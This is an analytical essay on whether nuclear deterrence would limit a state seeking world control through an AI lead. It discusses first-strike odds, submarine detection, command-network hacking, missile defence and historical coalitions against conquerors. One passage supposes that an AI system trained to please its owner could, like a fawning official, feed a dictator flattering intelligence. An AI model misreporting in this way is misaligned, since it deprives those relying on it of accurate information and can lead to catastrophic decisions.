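In their interview for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that nuclear deterrence is a key limit on what a lead in AI could achieve. While deterrence holds, the leading state could produce most of the world's output and win wars against weaker countries, but it couldn't dictate to rivals that can destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. If AI breaks deterrence, one state could threaten all the others and have little to fear in return.

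### Why a much weaker state can refuse

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the action look too harmful to itself or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The size of the arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive. A country with one undetected submarine could still destroy dozens of cities after an attack, whereas a thousand warheads kept in one depot could all be lost in a minute.

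Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can move around the country.

The United States has an economy about fifteen times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces. Winter-Levy said that it nevertheless has limited leverage over Russia, because contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about an issue will run a greater risk of nuclear war over it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia, but President Biden refused to send American troops to fight, because he thought a direct clash could start a third world war.

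Russia's nuclear arsenal did not prevent sanctions or arms deliveries to Ukraine, so a captured United States could still do a great deal of harm to a nuclear rival. But it would have much more difficulty winning the concessions that world control requires, such as an end to the rival's advanced AI projects. The rival's government would probably take very high risks to keep those projects, because without them it might never be able to refuse a demand again.

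### Finding and destroying the weapons

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. It could also combine these methods.

Strategists call a first strike that destroys an entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". Submarines are the main obstacle to one. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean for months at a time, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it and is already noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

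AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, such as sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites used to look for surface wakes. It could also guide fleets of underwater drones. But the attacker would need enormous numbers of sensors and drones, some of them in waters that the defender controls. The defender could also jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines.

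Missile trucks look easier to find, because intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting images. Defenders can respond quite cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and moving the real ones when it's cloudy. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures don't require the defender to have equally good AI.

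AI could also improve concealment. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, underwater drones could imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, and AI could insert fake images into satellite feeds. In its forecast, the old contest between hiding and finding speeds up, and any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise. During parts of the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

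### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An attacker with about a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has a 40% chance of missing at least one, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. For a 99% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each. Having more targets makes complete success less likely. With a 99% chance against each of a hundred missile trucks, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

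The outcomes would probably not be independent. Submarines of the same design have the same weaknesses, so a method that found one would probably find the others, and a flaw in the method might save them all. If all ten always sank or survived together, the chance of destroying all ten would be 95% rather than 60%. But the loss of one submarine could also warn the rest. If the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking the first, and the warning reduced the chance to 80% for each of the other nine, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 13%.

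Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets, so the attacker also has to consider that its calculations may be wrong. Suppose a ruler's advisers put the chance of success at 99%, but the ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that the enemy has completely fooled the tracking system, in which case the attack would fail. The overall chance of success is then only about 89%.

How confident an attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a first strike would break even:

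V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

*V* is the value of winning, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, *I* is the attacker's loss from carrying out the strike, whatever the outcome, and *π* is the probability of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. For the strike to break even, *V* has to be about 68 at a 60% chance of success, about 6 at 95%, and about 2 at 99%.

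By this formula, a ruler who badly wanted world control, or who cared little how many citizens died in the retaliation, would attack at much worse odds than other leaders would. The formula assumes that the attacker only weighs average gains against average losses, but most people would want far better odds than it implies before risking their own lives and their country.

The formula also counts one surviving submarine as the same failure as an untouched arsenal. Strategists disagree about whether the difference matters. Winter-Levy said that most academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal makes little difference, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But the American government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

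China has about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. China can raise that number by building more. It is on course to have about 1,500 warheads in 2035 (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*), when the same strike would leave 75.

### Cutting off the launch orders

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to keep orders from reaching the rest. Nuclear command networks include warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Estimates of the number of separate systems in the American network range from more than 150 to more than 250.

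Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess from outside. A cyberattack might blind the warning systems or delay an order while missiles were on their way. It would not damage command bunkers 700 metres underground, some of which could survive a direct nuclear hit. The attacker would also have to stay hidden inside the network for a long time beforehand. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

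Goldstein and Salib (2025) also argue, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive. The first ones contained no computers, and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. They accept that AI might hack the systems that transmit orders, but warn against assuming that an advanced AI could do anything.

Some countries have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to junior officers if it detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership. Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

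Goldstein and Salib think frightened governments might copy these arrangements or let more officers launch without permission. They consider this extremely dangerous because each change would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Governments have promised to keep a human involved in launch decisions, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what this requires.

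### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence would let an attacker make a few mistakes. The defences would have less than thirty minutes to detect missiles fired between continents, predict their paths and hit them as they travel at about twenty times the speed of sound. They might well stop a single missile, but if one submarine fired 200 warheads and the defences stopped 95%, ten would still get through.

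AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design better interceptors. But it needs reliable data about the decoys, and rivals can hide or falsify that data in their missile tests. Decoys are also cheap. Winter-Levy cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every weapon, and Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo with a range of thousands of miles.

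Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse the cost advantage that missiles have over missile defenses. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending race. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a full reversal, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. Cheaper hardware could also make many more surveillance satellites and underwater drones affordable.

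Pimpale's cost figures come partly from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31–51%. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold saving would require AI to make manufacturing and parts much cheaper too. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of many parts reflects design and testing. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

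### When defenders have too little time

Nearly all the reasons for confidence in deterrence assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. An intelligence explosion could make the leading state's AI far better within months, while a rival might need years to design and build new submarines.

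The attacker would also face delays. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years before it could disarm a rival. Other countries would see it launching thousands of satellites and interceptors, and would have some of that time to build more weapons or sabotage its AI.

Rival states might see nothing if the attacker only got better at analysing data it already collected. Winter-Levy considers this the more worrying case, since a state could learn to track missile trucks without building anything visible. It could gain a temporary advantage before its rivals knew they were vulnerable. But better analysis would not produce a missile shield, and it could reveal submarines only if existing sensors had already picked up traces of them.

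Other analysts disagree about how far AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some worry AI could find submarines and missile trucks or build a defence that no missile could get through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars had already warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning seventeen years later. No nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike since 2006, though this may be because leaders were cautious rather than because the scholars were wrong.

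Even the fear of losing its deterrent might make a government dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than sixty specialists, warns that countries might feel compelled to use their weapons before an attacker found them. A contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) thinks the urge to strike first could become overwhelming if a state believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its arsenal. *Against racing to AGI* points out that states on high alert would also have to take more ambiguous warning signs seriously. A captured state that was pulling ahead in AI might therefore cause a nuclear war before it could win one.

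### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For most of its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States had very few bombs. *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, gives the stockpile as two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was ready to use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and until 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. The stockpile then grew quickly, to about 170 bombs in 1949.

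Several prominent people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote that a realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviet Union should be told to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have its cities razed.

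The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted the Western powers to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought a war between two nuclear-armed blocs would be far worse than a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and he expected the Soviet government to give in. For some years he denied having supported such a threat, but he admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. Scholars still disagree about how close he came to recommending an actual attack.

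American leaders had practical reasons to hold back. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but concluded that it would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe or by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States had cut its armed forces from about twelve million in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947, so it could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union afterwards.

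They also had political and moral reasons. Winter-Levy said they doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and did not want their country to be the aggressor in another war. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, also rejected preventive war, predicting that many Americans would find it repugnant and that the Soviet Union could still overrun most of Eurasia.

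Finally, American officials thought they had more time. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first that August. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but even then, the Modern War Institute notes, some senior officials did not believe the monopoly was over. A government might misjudge a lead in AI even more badly, because a rival's progress in AI releases no particles into the air that aircraft could collect.

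Its nuclear monopoly did not give the United States much control over Soviet policy. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain flew in supplies for almost a year rather than threaten to bomb Moscow. Stalin's government guessed correctly that the Americans would not start an atomic war over the city.

### Would a captured state hold back too?

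Some of the American reasons would hardly restrain the rulers of a captured United States. They would not be short of weapons, since the country has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, roughly 1,770 of them deployed, according to an annual count by Hans Kristensen and his colleagues summarised in Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*. They would not have to answer to voters, and if AI systems had replaced their officers, they would not have to worry that someone might refuse the order. Robot soldiers might also let them occupy a defeated country, which the American army of 1948 was far from able to do.

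The practical danger would be much greater than in the 1940s, however, when the Soviet Union could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. Russia could now retaliate by destroying American cities, and the rulers might die or lose the data centres their power depended on.

Past dictatorships give some idea of how much this fear would weigh. In 1969, after fighting broke out on the Soviet–Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet leaders did not attack, even though China's arsenal was tiny, their own was enormous, and they had no elections to lose. But they decided such matters as a group, and a single ruler with no colleagues to persuade might take the chance.

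Such a ruler might also get worse advice. Officials who depend on a dictator's favour often report what the dictator wants to hear, and an AI system trained to please its owner could do the same. A president who was told that every Chinese submarine was in view might ask a sceptical admiral to check, but a dictator who had purged such admirals could mistake a 60% chance that the report was true for near certainty, and attack when a better-informed dictator would have waited.

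### States that depend on someone else's weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The other 29 members of NATO depend at least partly on American protection, as do Japan, South Korea and Australia. Russia extends similar protection to Belarus. Roughly 150 countries, including nearly all of Africa and Latin America, have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

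A captured United States could threaten most of these countries, including its own allies, without having to overcome a nuclear deterrent. The United States stores about a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, but the host governments cannot use them without American permission. Japan, South Korea and Germany have the industry to build their own weapons, but they would need time, and the new rulers would have a strong reason to stop them before they finished.

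Another nuclear power might offer protection, but its promise would be hard to believe. Henry Kissinger recognized in 1957 that opponents may not take a threat of all-out nuclear war seriously, because the risk of catastrophe for the country making it is so high (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib expect an AI superpower to win most wars over third countries, even if every nuclear arsenal remained intact.

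The captured state could also use nuclear threats to keep others from helping its victims. Fakti describes a survey experiment in which Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the general public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out. Survey respondents may judge differently from a government in a real crisis, but the result suggests that automation could make an aggressor's threats more effective.

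If deterrence held, a captured United States might be able to dominate most of the world's countries while the other eight nuclear powers stayed independent. Those eight have about 3.4 billion people, or roughly two fifths of humanity.

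## Whether states have united against would-be conquerors

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so if a captured great power threatened them, their best hope would probably be to resist together. Kenneth Waltz expected threatened states to do this. Modern European history seems to support him, since every ruler who tried to dominate the continent eventually failed, but in other parts of the world would-be conquerors have often succeeded.

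### State systems outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested Waltz's expectation on evidence from outside modern Europe. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the method and contains eight case studies. Two are on Rome, and the others cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

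A group of states counts as a system if each has to take the behaviour of the others into account. Hegemony means that one state effectively controls another's foreign policy, which is close to the veto form of world control. Kaufman and his co-editors ask how much of a system one state controls in this way. They class a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it militarily and politically.

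By this measure, the outcome in the cases studied "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, Rome the Mediterranean and the Mauryan empire most of India. Greece in the fifth century BC is the clearest exception, because the city-states kept Persia out.

Dominating most of a system is much less than controlling all of it. Rome, for example, never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east. Resistance can also work for a long time before it fails. In China, five states tried and failed to dominate the others over more than three centuries, and then a sixth succeeded. One could reasonably emphasise those three centuries when judging what is normal, but a single success might be enough for lock-in.

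*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that such a balance is not the normal condition of international politics, though a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. The historian Paul Schroeder had already argued that European states, too, often failed to balance. *Correspondence* (1995), a published reply, accused him of conceptual mistakes but accepted his evidence that states in general do not balance.

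Three bids for dominance show how the outcome can vary:

| | Qin | Napoleonic France | Nazi Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the state | Hereditary rulers | A general who took power in a coup in 1799 | A party leader who removed the checks on his power in 1933–34 |
| Main advantage | Officials who could tax and conscript nearly every household | Mass conscription and promotion by merit | Early and rapid rearmament |
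| Lasting coalition of the main rivals | None | 1813, almost 14 years after the coup | December 1941, almost 9 years after Hitler took office |
| Outcome | Conquered all six rivals by 221 BC | Lost in 1814 and again in 1815 | Lost in 1945 |

### Qin

Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares ancient China with early modern Europe. Qin was a fairly weak state on China's western edge until its rulers began reforms in 356 BC. They gave land to all registered men and taxed most of what it produced beyond subsistence. They replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, and built an administration that reached individual households. They could then conscript almost the whole male population.

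Before the reforms, Qin had started 7% of the wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 such wars, or 54% of the total, and won 47 of them. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

The other states were slow to see Qin as the main danger. For decades Qi, a rival in the east, looked stronger, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC, removing one of the few states capable of stopping Qin. Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, asks why the same group of states contained Wei and Qi but not Qin. Hui attributes this partly to Qin's late rise, which let it copy methods that others had tested and claim for a while that it was only recovering its old position. By the time the threat was unmistakable, 72 years after the reforms began, most of the others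 were badly weakened.

Qin also worked to divide its opponents. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon its alliance with Qi. (A *li* is about half a kilometre.) Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu's furious king attacked Qin twice, lost both times and had to give up 600 *li* of his own territory. Qi did not intervene. Qin killed captured soldiers in large numbers, so that defeated states could not rebuild their armies.

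By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and its six rivals combined were no longer a match for it on paper. But ten years later an alliance under a single commander from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six states one after another.

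The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC after widespread rebellions. The Han dynasty then used Qin's administration to rebuild the empire, so China did not return to its old system of independent states. Rulers who unify a system of states may therefore lose power soon afterward, while the unified state survives.

### Napoleonic France

For most of the three centuries before the French Revolution, no European ruler had anything like Qin's administration. The kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices, and were often close to bankruptcy. Hui argues that this weakness is much of the reason Europe stayed divided. If she is right, Europe's long record of failed conquests is weaker evidence that states unite against would-be conquerors than it looks.

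The Revolution removed many of these limits. It brought in universal conscription, taxes collected by the state and promotion by merit, which gave France large armies at a much lower cost. Napoleon Bonaparte, a product of that system, seized power in November 1799. Austria and Britain were already at war with France, and the coup did not make them fight harder. Austria lost two major battles and made peace in 1801, and Britain did so in 1802.

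War soon resumed, but Napoleon rarely had to fight all his rivals together. Prussia stayed out in 1805 while he defeated Austria and Russia, and Austria stayed out in 1806 when he crushed Prussia. When Austria fought him again in 1809, Russia was officially his ally. Hui thinks that Napoleon, at the height of his power around 1810, was close to putting Europe on the same path as ancient China.

Napoleon's dependence on allies was a serious weakness. When he invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 soldiers, his allies supplied half of them. Qin had raised an army of the same size from only its own people, although all the warring states together had perhaps 20 million inhabitants, fewer than France. Napoleon also could not destroy the armies of defeated countries whose help he might need. After the disaster in Russia, Prussia and Austria changed sides, and in 1813 Britain, Russia, Prussia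 and Austria all fought France at once for the first time. Britain was rich enough to pay the others to keep fighting, and in March 1814 the four promised not to make peace separately.

Scholars disagree about what defeated Napoleon. John Vasquez credits overexpansion rather than balancing by other states. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutral and friendly states, so the attack on Russia was not a mistake in itself. In her account, success depends on the order and method of conquest and on how much strength the victims keep.

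A captured state with robot soldiers would be more like Qin than France because it would not need foreign troops who might change sides. If it still needed foreign chips, it would share some of Napoleon's dependence on other states.

### Germany from 1933 to 1945

Adolf Hitler became chancellor legally in January 1933. He used emergency powers and a frightened parliament to remove the checks on his office, banned other parties, and took over the president's powers in August 1934. This was an executive coup, and within a few years he tried to dominate Europe.

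Other governments mostly treated the takeover as Germany's own business. Poland signed a non-aggression pact with the new regime in January 1934, and in June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy up to 35% the size of its own. Germany was not yet very dangerous, because the Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men. It had no technological lead like the one people fear from AI, but it rearmed earlier and faster than its neighbours and had several million men under arms by September 1939.

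Britain, France and Italy announced a common front against German rearmament in April 1935, but it collapsed within a year. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the border regions of Czechoslovakia, and Poland and Hungary took other parts. German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939, and sixteen days later Britain promised to defend Poland.

That decision was quick, but no full coalition followed. In August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany. It joined in dividing Poland and sold Germany grain and oil until Germany invaded it in June 1941. Denmark and Norway stayed neutral, and Germany occupied both in 1940. France fell in six weeks despite having a large army and a major ally. The United States supplied Britain but entered the war only in December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and, four days later, Germany declared war.

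Germany's own decisions therefore completed the alliance that defeated it. Once Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were all fighting Germany, they had far more people, factories and oil than it did, and stayed allied until it surrendered. A more patient dictator might have faced only Britain for much longer. Hui thinks the result could have been different and criticises scholars who treat it as evidence of a universal law.

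Neither Napoleon's coup nor Hitler's takeover caused other states to unite, which is some evidence that a coup in a great power would not immediately alarm the rest of the world. But neither France nor Germany was already far ahead of every rival, and foreign governments might react faster to a coup in a country that was.

### Why coalitions come late or not at all

Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that did nothing to help. Each would therefore prefer to leave the fighting to the others, which political scientists call buck-passing. Suppose that each of five countries would lose 100 if the conqueror succeeded, and that each can spend 10 to reduce the chance of this by five percentage points. A country that acts alone spends 10 for an expected benefit of 5. If all five act, each spends 10 for an expected benefit of 25. They would all gain from an agreement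 to act, but each would gain even more if the other four kept to it while it did nothing.

States far from the danger have the most reason to wait, because sending an army is expensive for them and they can hope that the conqueror's neighbours will exhaust it. Distance can also mislead states. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a country may side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour, and so help the more dangerous of the two. European governments that feared Russia might side with a captured United States against it.

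Other states join the stronger side, which is called bandwagoning. Weak ones may accept a mild form of control because they expect resistance to destroy them. Stronger ones may hope for a share of the gains, as the Soviet Union did in Poland. Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher who lived through the last decades before unification, thought that submitting to a strong state and helping others resist it were both bad choices. He argued that states that submitted to Qin lost land until nothing remained, and states that kept rescuing weak neighbours wore out their own armies.

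A clever conqueror can make it even harder for states to unite by offering them different terms. The rulers of a captured state could promise one ally continued protection, another cheap access to AI and a third a free hand against its neighbour. If their lead was growing quickly, they would not need to keep these promises for long.

Governments may also have good reasons to wait. They are often unsure what a rising state wants, and a quarrel could turn a harmless neighbour into an enemy. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* includes the value of delay, the rising state's actions and the balance of forces among the factors that shape their response. Britain used the year after Munich to build fighters and radar stations, though Germany also grew stronger and gained the Czech arms industry. Delay makes sense only if the defenders are arming at least as fast as the aggressor, and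 they might not keep pace with a state whose AI was improving itself.

Some states recognise the danger but can't respond well. Reforms that strengthen a country usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them. Qin's rivals had all attempted reforms like Qin's, but by the time they most needed to improve those reforms, they had lost much of the land, men and money they would have used.

### How far the old cases apply

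No conqueror has controlled the whole world. Qin ruled perhaps 20 million people. Its success shows that one state can defeat every other state in a system, but not that anyone could do the same across several continents and eight billion people.

Past conquerors never faced rivals with nuclear weapons. An isolated state in ancient China was nearly always doomed, but a nuclear power able to retaliate after a first strike could hold out alone. Dividing opponents would therefore be much less effective against Russia or China than it was against Chu, though it could still work against countries without nuclear protection.

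Other differences favour a modern conqueror. Several European bids failed partly because large powers from the edge of the continent or beyond it joined the opposing side, first Russia and later the United States. A state trying to control the whole world would face no such newcomers, because every country is already part of the international system. Modern states also have the kind of administration that eased Qin's final conquests. A conqueror who takes over the tax office, the population register and the police can start giving orders through them almost immediately.

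National feeling, by contrast, makes conquest harder, because people who are attached to their own country resist foreign rule more fiercely. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that international acceptance of national self-determination helped end the European colonial empires. A veto would offend people less than occupation would, which is another reason to expect a conqueror to prefer it.

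Speed may be the most important difference. Qin needed 135 years from its first reforms to its last conquest, and the coalition against Hitler took almost nine years to form. If AI gave one country a decisive advantage within a year or two, a coalition that took that long to form would be far too late. But governments can decide much faster than they can arm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces within three days, but Germany took two years to reach NATO's spending target of 2% of output.

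### Why nobody united against the United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no equal. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. But France remained an American ally, and in 2009 it rejoined NATO's military command. *World Out of Balance* (2011), a set of comments on American dominance, describes the other powers as unable and unwilling to confront the United States, and notes that European defence spending had fallen.

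T. V. Paul argued that states had balanced in a quieter way. *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), a review of his book of that name, summarises his idea of "soft balancing", in which states use institutions and diplomacy to obstruct a dominant power instead of forming a military alliance. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander considered this only ordinary diplomatic friction. This opposition didn't stop the invasion, and similar efforts would be a poor defence against a regime that wanted world control.

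Another explanation is that resistance looked hopeless. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that dissatisfied governments could see they were unable to overturn American primacy. They think the United States is still the only power of its rank. In a reply, *The End of the American Era*, Joshua Shifrinson accepts that the United States is the strongest country but denies that the world is still unipolar. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts China and Russia as great powers too. On that view, China's military growth may be the balancing that Waltz expected, though it came about twenty years late and without a large alliance.

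Stephen Walt's theory suggests a third explanation, that most states did not feel threatened enough. The United States was an ocean away from the other major powers, did not try to annex them, and let them grow rich. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States must accommodate its main competitors' economic growth to remain dominant. Nuclear powers in particular had little reason to fear conquest and so little need for an alliance.

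These explanations lead to different predictions about a captured United States. If Walt's is right, a coup followed by threats could turn many allies against Washington. Trying to stop other countries from developing AI would also end the tolerance that Monteiro considers necessary. But if governments held back because they thought resistance was futile, a coup would not make them stronger, and it might make them more cautious because the new rulers would be quicker to punish them. Both motives were probably present after 1991, so allied governments might turn hostile to the new rulers fairly quickly but avoid an open break until they had some chance of surviving it.

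### When resistance has succeeded

Resistance has worked best when states acted while they were still stronger together than the aggressor. The Allies of 1813 and 1941 did so despite their delays, but Qin's neighbours had mostly lost the chance by 257 BC. The leading state in AI might become stronger than all the others combined without taking any territory, so other governments would have to judge its strength from things such as computing power and robot production, which are harder to observe than territorial gains.

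It also helped to have at least one strong country that the aggressor could not reach. Britain kept fighting Napoleon when others gave up, and later kept fighting Hitler until the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war. In both wars, the English Channel gave it time. A nuclear power with secure weapons could do something similar now, but it would have to be willing to help others as well as protect itself.

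Successful coalitions found ways to prevent their members from making separate deals with the enemy. The four powers of 1814 promised not to make such deals, and 26 governments made a similar promise in January 1942. The alliance that nearly stopped Qin had a single commander and broke up when he was gone. Countries that waited until after a coup to seek such promises from each other would be negotiating while the new rulers offered each of them a better deal.

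Napoleon and Hitler both made too many new enemies before defeating the ones they already had. Qin usually avoided this, and a captured state that did the same would be much harder to resist. It could leave the nuclear powers alone at first, reassure most of its allies and put pressure on one or two weaker countries at a time. To resist it, other governments would have to take serious risks for another country while the danger to themselves was still uncertain.

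## How autocracies have ended and what part other states played

People living under a world regime could get no help from abroad. How much this would reduce their chances of escaping autocracy depends on how much other states have helped end autocracies in the past. Foreign armies have ended only a small share of autocracies. But counts of endings usually record the final event, such as a coup or an election, so they can miss foreign influence, which often comes earlier.

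### Counting the endings

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Of these, 226 had ended and 54 were still in power in 2010. *New Data Set* defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and makes policy, so a regime can outlast its ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. The median regime lasted 14 years, while the average ruler lasted about seven.

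More than half of the autocratic regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979, when a clerical regime replaced the Shah's. Fewer than a quarter of all changes of autocratic leader led to democracy.

QoG's *Regime Failure*, a guide to this data from the University of Gothenburg, lists nine kinds of ending, including military coups, popular uprisings, lost elections, rule changes by insiders, and foreign invasion. Geddes and colleagues class coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as coerced endings, and elections and insider rule changes as uncoerced. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of uncoerced ones. Since somewhat under half of all endings led to democracy, these figures imply that about half of all endings, or slightly more, were coerced.

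The political scientist Milan Svolik gives a finer breakdown in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), but he counts rulers rather than regimes. Between 1946 and 2008, 303 autocratic rulers lost power by unconstitutional means:

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
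| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table leaves out rulers who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules, so the share of foreign interventions among all departures is even lower. Foreign intervention probably ended a similar share of regimes. Geddes and colleagues name three regimes that foreign occupation brought down: the Dominican Republic's in 1965, Afghanistan's in 2001 and Iraq's in 2003. Foreign armies also toppled others, such as Idi Amin's in Uganda in 1979 and Manuel Noriega's in Panama in 1989. Even twenty such cases would be only 9% of the 226 endings.

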